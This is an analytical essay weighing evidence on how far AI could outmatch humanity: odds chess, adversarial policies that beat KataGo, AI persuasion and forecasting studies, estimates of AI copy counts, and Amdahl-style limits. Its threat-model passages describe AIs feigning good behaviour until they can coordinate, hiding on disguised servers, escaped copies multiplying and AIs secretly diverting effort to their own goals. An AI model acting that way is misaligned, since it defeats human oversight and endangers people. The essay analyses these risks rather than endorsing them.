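How far AI could surpass people at a task depends on headroom, the room for improvement above the best human performance. Grace thinks headroom varies enormously. A machine cannot beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Grace expects more headroom in contests against an opponent, in work where thinking time is the bottleneck, and in tasks that people do very inefficiently, such as mental arithmetic. She did not know how far above today's ratings perfect chess would be.

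Odds chess suggests that room for improvement also depends on the opponent. Top engines mostly draw with each other in normal chess, so even a perfect engine might gain little against them. But in odds games against people, Leela gained hundreds of Elo points in about two years, and the Leela Chess Zero team expects its odds play to keep improving much faster than its standard chess. Similarly, in politics or war, an AI might have little room to outperform a perfect strategist but plenty of room to exploit people's mistakes. Grace adds that the gains could cancel out if both sides had AI, as when an AI prosecutor faces an equally brilliant AI defence lawyer.

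### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Much weaker opponents can sometimes beat a superhuman program without any handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

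In the best-known attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. One likely reason is that KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and good players rarely produce such positions. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot without a computer's help during play.

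KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. The second trained KataGo against a series of new attackers, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defences, respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

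So a mind can be far above the human level on average and still have weaknesses that people can find and use. This could help people facing a stronger AI, but they may need access to it first. The researchers found KataGo's weakness by having their program play a fixed copy of it over and over, and the copy could neither learn from those games nor refuse to play. A hostile AI might not leave a copy of itself for people to study, although AI companies would have copies of any system they had trained.

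Leela has a milder weakness. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, shows three draws against it at rook odds. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could break through, then moved his king back and forth. He could not have outplayed Leela in an open position, but he only wanted to avoid losing. A weaker party in a real conflict may also find it much easier to survive than to win, though it could not rely on a rule that declares a draw when positions repeat.

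### People playing with engines

People can also narrow the gap by using engines. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited the amateurs' win to their skill at guiding their computers and their better way of working with them.

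This human contribution has since become very small. Engines are now so strong that a person who overrules one in a fast game usually makes a worse move. In correspondence chess, which allows engines and gives players days to think, nearly all games between top players end in draws.

A person using a good chess engine is still a peer of another engine, but mainly because of the engine they use. If the same were true of more important work, people could keep their place in the balance of power by owning AI systems about as good as their rivals', even after they stopped contributing much themselves. But those systems would have to follow their owners' wishes, and chess is no evidence that they would, because a chess engine has no wishes of its own.

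### What chess leaves out

Nobody knows how large an advantage people would need in a conflict with AI for it to be equivalent to an extra queen in chess. An extra queen gives a player roughly 30% more material, but titotal accepts that the equivalent would have to be far more than 30% more people, because human generals have often won when heavily outnumbered. The resource gap could also be much larger than in chess, since a rogue AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces.

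Many features of the real world would help the more intelligent side. Chess players see the whole board and know who their opponent is, whereas an AI might hide its plans until it was ready to act. A chess player cannot invent a new piece, and Leela cannot win over its opponent's knights the way Cortés won over local allies. Chess players also take turns, while an AI that thought and acted faster might do many things before anyone responded.

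The rules of chess also protect Leela, because people cannot switch it off when it starts winning, and losing does it no harm. By December 2025, Leela's odds bots had played over a million games, and their developers could change the network or the search after every disappointing result. An AI that tried to seize power and failed would probably not get a second chance, because people would shut it down or watch its successors much more closely.

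## Persuasion and forecasting: testing a predicted ceiling on AI's advantage

A chess engine beats grandmasters partly because it can examine far more positions than they can. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that many important tasks are like chess, and gave forecasting and persuasion as two that are not. Both matter for power because an AI trying to overcome humanity would have to anticipate events and win people over. Researchers have since compared AI with human experts at both tasks.

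### Power through tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing the intelligence of different species tells us little about what AI could do, because intelligence is not well defined and nobody can measure it on a single scale. They prefer to compare power, which humans have gained through better tools and knowledge rather than better brains. They count AI among those tools, so they expect advances in AI to improve human abilities too.

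The complaint about measurement is the weaker part of this argument. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, mentions a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though size, like intelligence, is hard to define (a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner). A large enough difference in intelligence might be just as clear.

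The claim about power is harder to answer. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks political power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. People could still lose most of their power this way, though probably more slowly and visibly than to a single AI.

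Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, list three kinds of limit on human ability. Chess players are limited by computation, writers by the task itself, and medical researchers by knowledge. More computing power helps enormously with chess, but it helps less if the best writing is already about as good as writing can be, or if researchers need the results of a trial that nobody has run.

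Grace argues that AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools. An AI that made art by itself would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022. If people always have tools about as good as the AI systems they face, those systems might never gain an overwhelming advantage. But a person who has to read and approve everything a tool produces loses much of the tool's speed, and that loss matters a great deal in persuasion.

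### What they predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have some basic software to help them. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This is narrower than a claim that AI will never be better than people at forecasting or persuasion. They quote the prediction in a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

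Their reason for the first part is that good human forecasters may already be close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains even when the available information is used as well as possible. Better polls can lower this limit. But they think the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a trained team with ordinary software can reach almost all the achievable accuracy, and a much faster machine would add little.

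Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded them for getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misunderstood them, because the human abilities they mean come from training and tools, not biology. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show that trained teams are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor call that a hypothesis, and the obvious test is whether anything forecasts better than those teams.

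In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman argue more generally that an AI's advantage in planning should shrink as its plans reach further ahead. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but neither can do much better than the seasonal average for a day several months away. Barak and Edelman expect the same in economics and politics, so people who used AI for short-term tasks might be able to compete with an AI pursuing long-term plans.

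AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a newsletter post from July 2026, gives some evidence for such a ceiling. Its author once helped compare prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with polls and simple statistical models. The markets were only very slightly better at predicting American football, baseball and Hollywood box-office takings. The author thinks even a superintelligence could not do much better than giving the stronger of two top teams a 60% chance of winning.

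But the same author denies that this makes forecasting a good test of AI in general, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game with no skill involved. AI could be hardly better than people at forecasting and still far better at mathematics, programming and most other things. An AI might also gain power without seeing far ahead, as Cortés did in Mexico, where he could not have predicted the course of his war and repeatedly changed his plans. Chaos makes a ten-year plot unreliable, but whoever reacts fastest when events go wrong may have an advantage.

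### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The results first appeared in June 2026, and a later version adds a follow-up survey from September.

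In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had strong reasons to try. In every group except the random laypeople, the best four won prizes of £1,000 down to £250. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which depended on how they did relative to AI. The selected laypeople were the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in an earlier persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They even chose the ten policy issues. This is how far each group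 moved people's attitudes compared with the control group:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with an AI coach | 9.7 |
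| AI | Six models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with other people. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues now describe the AI as more than three times as effective, whereas in accounts of the June version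 the figure was nearly three times. Both figures compare increases over the control group, so if people in that group also gave something, the ratio between the average total donations was smaller.

### Speed and length

The debaters received unusually thorough coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their results improved by only one point, which could easily be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

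The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the AI had to write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

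So AI's advantage here seems to have come from speed and quantity, not quality. With the same number of words, it did as well as some of the world's best debaters after weeks of preparation, but no better. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people said they learned less from it and found its arguments weaker. Across 13 groups of conversations with humans and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

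That correlation does not prove that the claims persuaded people. The limits changed both the speed and length of messages, and the experiment did not vary the number of claims separately. People may instead have trusted a partner who seemed to know a lot. True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

Typing probably exaggerated the gap. The debaters could not paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had replied, so they typed only about 34 words a minute. At a normal speaking pace of about 150, they could have said around 240 words in the time they took to type 54. In a spoken debate, an AI would gain little from composing its speech instantly because it would have to talk at a speed the listener could follow, though it might still win through some other advantage.

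The ban on pasting also kept AI-written text out of the debaters' messages, so the experiment did not make the comparison that Grace recommends. A debater with an AI assistant might well have matched the AI, but mainly by sending what the assistant wrote.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' appeals had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation with an AI rarely changes someone's politics permanently, but nobody yet knows what many conversations would do.

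### AI against superforecasters

AI was clearly behind the best human forecasters until recently. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran quarterly contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters. According to the forum post *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AI systems trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the gap was not shrinking at first. People still led in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026) launched a new AI benchmark. The company projected that AI might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

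Some AI systems may have reached this level sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The benchmark includes dataset questions, which ask about series of figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often require judgement about one-off events. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list, which includes a system once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved.

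Across all questions, the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and superforecasters. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not prove that the systems were as accurate as superforecasters, because the test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

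A more serious problem is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on later questions, and accepts that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters of 2024 also lacked the AI tools they would use today. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

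*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different doubt about the market questions because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so anyone can do well by copying it. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did better by more than chance could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. This suggests that neither has shown much skill beyond what the market price already reflected, which fits the idea of a ceiling fairly well.

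AI has also won a live contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The human competitors could use AI, as many top forecasters now do, so this was closer to the comparison Grace asks for. But it was a single season, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head tests.

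Some developers have made money by betting against the markets. One Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be very hard to do if market prices were always as good as forecasts can get. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and we hear much less about people who tried something similar and lost. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June.

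As in persuasion, much of AI's strength in forecasting comes from how much information it can handle. Telling the Future says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another to learn about the Pope's travel plans. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time to look everything up. The author now thinks judgement matters less than it seemed to, because a machine can do the research instead.

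### How the prediction has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has not clearly failed. The best evidence so far shows that AI has about caught up, and a narrow win in one tournament, on questions that went well beyond geopolitics, is not enough to refute the prediction. However, AI went from well behind to roughly level in little more than a year, and nothing in the results suggests it will stop there. The hypothesis that people are already near the limit would be wrong if AI systems beat a new group of superforecasters by a wide margin, but it will look much more plausible than it does now if they stay level as the models improve.

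The forecasts that matter most for power predict what would happen if someone chose one strategy instead of another. They are also the least tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

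On persuasion, the broader idea behind the prediction has failed, at least for text. Narayanan and Kapoor gave persuasion as an example of a task where human limitations matter too little for AI to pull far ahead. In these experiments, the limits on how fast people can recall and type facts gave AI a large advantage. It moved attitudes over 50% more than the elite debaters did before coaching.

The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the experiments did not test that. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an action, and the policy may be a good one. Giving away up to £1 costs the donor something, but most people who give to a children's charity are glad they did. A proper test would involve something people later regretted, such as falling for a scam, and researchers could not ethically do much of that. Fraud cases may eventually provide the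 evidence. People might resist much harder when they have something to lose, so AI's lead over human persuaders may not carry over to such cases.

### From persuading people to controlling institutions

Winning arguments with individuals gives an AI much less power than it might seem, partly because how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. *Don't Panic Yet*, an analysis of AI in the 2024 elections published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that mass persuasion is difficult, that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, and that voters' circumstances and backgrounds influence them more than anything AI produces. Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

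Institutions can also resist a persuasive person. A minister convinced by an argument may still need money from the treasury, votes in parliament and a court's approval, and the people who control these will hear from the other side. They also know each other, whereas the persuaders in the experiments were all strangers. If Patel is right about authority and trust, an AI would need a long record of good advice, or a human sponsor, before its arguments could persuade an institution.

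But an AI would not need to persuade the public if it could persuade the few people who make a particular decision. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as one such group. An auditor or a minister's adviser may consult the same AI every day, so it is not very reassuring that the effect of a single conversation fades. The companies that build these systems might gain even more, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. If both sides in a dispute relied on the same company's AI, that company could tilt the outcome without either side noticing.

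AI's lead disappeared when it had to write short, slow messages, so institutions can partly defend themselves with simple limits on the length and speed of arguments. Courts already limit the length of written arguments, and parliaments limit speaking time. Such rules give the other side a chance to check and answer claims. They help less against an AI adviser whose work officials read all day. And a ministry that accepts only two pages from each person could still receive a million different letters from one AI.

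## Millions of fast copies: what number and speed add, and where they stop helping

An AI system that can do a job can do it many times at once, because its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, starts its argument about the danger of large numbers from an estimate of how many copies there would be.

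### From one training run to a population

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. During training, a developer's computers run the model through trillions of words and adjust its parameters. A finished copy processes only a few words per second, so once training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed that it would take 10^30 FLOP to train the first AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He also assumed that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total running time:

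10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used for training could therefore run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google, over 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer's machines did 10^30 operations in a year, they could run 300 million copies at a time. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post that compares estimates of this kind, assumes a more typical training run of 100 days. Doing the same training in that time would take faster machines, which could run over a billion copies. The post also cites Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who estimated that the computers that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of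 it, each producing ten words per second. GPT-4 could not replace a remote worker, but the estimate shows that training a real model takes far more computation than running a copy of it.

Karnofsky's two inputs are much less certain. They come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, and says the report's central estimates would give even more copies. The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run each copy. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation to run and the training computation stayed the same, there would be 3 million copies for a year instead of 300 million.

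Running costs could easily be that much higher, because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it reason at length before it replies. *Counting AGIs* accounts for this by measuring how much a model achieves per token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. If a model needs 1,000 tokens where a person would need one, the estimated number of workers falls by a factor of 1,000. One reader of the post expects the first transformative AI to use every available technique and a vast amount of computation, so there might be very few copies at first. Another thinks such a system would find ways to make itself more efficient within days. If that guess is even roughly right, a small initial population would not give people much time.

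The developer might also get access to far more computers than it trained on. A third reader argues that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid every other customer for cloud computing, since it could turn each rented machine into revenue. Most of the world's chips might then run such systems. The reply is that existing contracts tie up much of this capacity, which would slow the company down but probably not stop it.

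### Rechecking the numbers with real computers

The research group Epoch AI made a similar calculation in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), using estimates of the computers OpenAI actually had. It estimated that OpenAI could devote about 10^25 FLOP per day to running its models and that GPT-5 was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens per day. The number of workers this amounts to depends almost entirely on the conversion method. The second row of the table applies Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy to the same computers.

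| Assumed cost of one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain | About 100,000 |
| 10^14 FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed | About 1 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, from GPT-5's use on software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 240,000 tokens per workday, from the speed of human thought | About 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do. Seven million good debuggers who cannot run a project are not equivalent to seven million employees, though the estimate becomes more meaningful as AI learns to do more of a job.

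OpenAI's computers of 2025 would have needed about 270 years to do the 10^30 operations in Karnofsky's example. To do them in 100 days, the company would have needed about 1,000 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025, and five years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 1,000. But each quadrupling requires many more chips and power stations than the last, so growth is unlikely to stay that fast for long.

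For a present-day comparison, Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000 agents at a time in September 2026, similar to the staff of one large company and a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's population. Anthropic's figure is a count of agents at work, while the other figures are estimates of how many the hardware could support, so the difference does not show that Karnofsky was wrong. An agent is also a poor unit of labour, because it may finish a day's work in minutes or spend the whole night pursuing a mistake.

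AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on only 6 percent of the company's computing power. The projection depends on large efficiency gains from AI systems that do AI research.

### Are numbers enough?

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a large, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even though they had no bodies here and were no more intelligent than we are. AIs in the same position could earn money, rent more computers, run more copies of themselves and research ways to run each copy more cheaply.

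People could still switch off the computers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they could act together, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, hopeless attacks. Meanwhile, the AIs would look for a safe headquarters, perhaps on servers rented by human allies or on a company's servers that they made appear to be doing ordinary work. He thinks limiting AI to a few copies would not remove the danger, because the world would then be full of computers on which a single escaped copy could multiply.

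He does not expect a balance of power among companies and governments to help, because he treats all the AIs as one side. This premise does a lot of the work in his argument, which begins by supposing that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. Copies of one model might well have the same aims. Models from rival companies would need some way to trust each other, and anything that let them verify each other's intentions might also help their human overseers. (The record of AI hacking in 2026 includes some evidence on how real agents coordinate.)

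Grace adds that the danger depends on how much of the total AI labour goes towards the AIs' own goals, since most of it would go to work people assigned. All AIs together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. Her point is reassuring when there are few agents. If 30,000 agents put 1 percent of their effort into their own plans unnoticed, that would equal the work of 300 agents. With 300 million agents, it would equal the work of 3 million, more people than any country has in its active armed forces.

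Still, 300 million AIs of human ability would at first be more like a large country than a match for everyone else combined. Karnofsky's conclusion depends on how much further they could grow and how well they could turn thinking into weapons, factories and territory. He makes a good case that AI could become a peer competitor without superintelligence. To outclass humanity without it, the AIs would need to increase their numbers and resources faster than people could respond.

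### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He returned to the idea in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He thought a competent national security official would probably call this the most serious threat in a century, and possibly ever.

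Yet Amodei does not think these geniuses could transform the world in days. Economists talk about the returns to labour or capital, meaning how much one gains by adding more of it. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, and lists five things that could limit what more of it would achieve:

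- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
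- People have laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials, that are hard to change.
- Physical laws set some absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation requires a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects all of these except the physical laws to become less restrictive with time. A country of geniuses could speed up building a bigger accelerator, or find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. His main evidence comes from biology, where he thinks about one major discovery per year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If what they lacked was an idea, more thinkers might have found it sooner. He guesses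 that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

CRISPR is a good example of a delay that more thinking might have shortened, but it is easy to see in hindsight which neglected fact mattered. Amodei also notes that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and takes this as a sign of skill. It may partly be because successful scientists get better laboratories and more money, in which case extra intelligence without the laboratories would achieve less.

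A reader in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* does not see how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it, when AI might put many times more thought into it than our whole civilisation has put into any topic. That is a fair warning against treating today's delays as permanent. But some bottlenecks may have no way around them, and finding a way around the others may require slow experiments.

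Amodei listed these limits to show how quickly AI could do good, and they offer less protection against a hostile AI. He says a well-aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. An AI trying to seize power might be willing to do both, so it could test a drug without permission or steal the data it needed, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### How much can a fast mind learn from little data?

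Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) challenges the idea that a lack of data would hold back a superior mind for long. It is set in a world where the average person would score 140 on an IQ test. The stars begin to change brightness in a pattern, and people realise they are receiving pictures from outside their universe. They have a very long time to study each picture before the next one comes, and they work out a great deal about the senders' physics from just a few. They are living in a simulation on the computers of the senders, who are less intelligent and think far more slowly. The simulated humans eventually outwit them.

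In the story, people stand in for an AI, and the slow, rather dim senders stand in for its builders. Yudkowsky also claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, as a hypothesis worth considering though perhaps not the leading one.

Einstein's work gives this some support, since he developed general relativity largely by reasoning from a few known facts, such as that all objects fall at the same rate. But three frames of a falling apple fit Newton's theory just as well. Physicists needed much more precise observations to decide between the two, including measurements of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. Amodei's particle physicists are in a similar position, since they have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Greater intelligence can reduce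 the data needed to think of the right answer and help in choosing which experiment to do first, but somebody still has to do the experiment if several answers fit everything already known.

How much this would restrain an AI in a conflict depends on what it needed to find out. Developing a new kind of weapon might require years of tests. Breaking into a computer system or imitating a government official would take data that people have already produced in enormous quantities, and the AI would see within seconds whether an attempted break-in had worked.

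### The arithmetic of waiting

Simple arithmetic shows how much a bottleneck limits the value of speed. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time is thinking. The remaining share, 1 − p, is everything else, such as waiting for results or moving materials. If AI does the thinking s times as fast, the thinking takes p/s and the rest takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole task becomes faster by a factor of:

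1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. It therefore applies to the number of copies as well as their speed. If 100 copies can divide the thinking perfectly, s is 100 even if each copy thinks no faster than a person. In practice s would be lower, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones and the copies have to combine their work.

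| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up when thinking is 100 times as fast | Speed-up when thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

A ten-year project might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting. If an AI did the thinking 100 times as fast, the eight years would shrink to about a month, but the project would still take 25 months. Making the AI ten times faster again would save less than four weeks. The developers would then gain much more by shortening the wait.

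The formula treats the non-thinking part of a task as fixed, but an AI might also automate or reorganise that part, so people can accept the formula and still disagree about how fast AI could change the world. Robots could run a laboratory through the night. Ten experiments once done one after another could sometimes run at the same time, and a better theory might make half of them unnecessary. If the AI in the ten-year project also cut the waiting to a quarter, the whole project would become 17 times as fast instead of 4.8. If it cut the waiting to a tenth, the project would become almost 36 times as fast and take a little over three months.

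Some of these changes need only better planning. Those that require building new machines would probably take years, even with excellent designs, because the first robot factories would rely on existing suppliers and workers. An AI would therefore get the largest early gains in work that is almost entirely thinking and computing, such as software and hacking, and would be much slower to build an army.

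Defenders also have to think, and their thinking may not speed up. If a government needs 24 hours to meet and agree on a response, an opponent thinking 100 times as fast has the equivalent of 100 days to prepare its next move. It may not be able to do much in the physical world in that time, but it can plan for everything the government might decide. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by agreeing on responses in advance, or by letting their own AI systems respond, though they would then depend on those systems.

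### What happened when coding got faster

Software development should be one of the best cases for AI, since it doesn't depend on slow physical processes such as cell growth. A field study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, published in July 2026, found that the developers submitted pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before accepting it.

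Field data of this kind can show that developers get more changes ready for review in their normal jobs, where they deal with old code and colleagues as well as the kinds of tasks set in laboratory experiments. But pull request counts do not show whether the changes are as large or useful as before. Developers who use AI may, for instance, split their work into smaller pieces. A rise above a baseline also does not show how much AI contributed unless we know what the same developers would have done without it.

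Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, according to results MIT Sloan described in September 2026. Downloads did not show a corresponding increase. Because the researchers measured several stages, their results show roughly where the extra activity stops turning into extra output, which a count of pull requests cannot show, though they are less informative about why.

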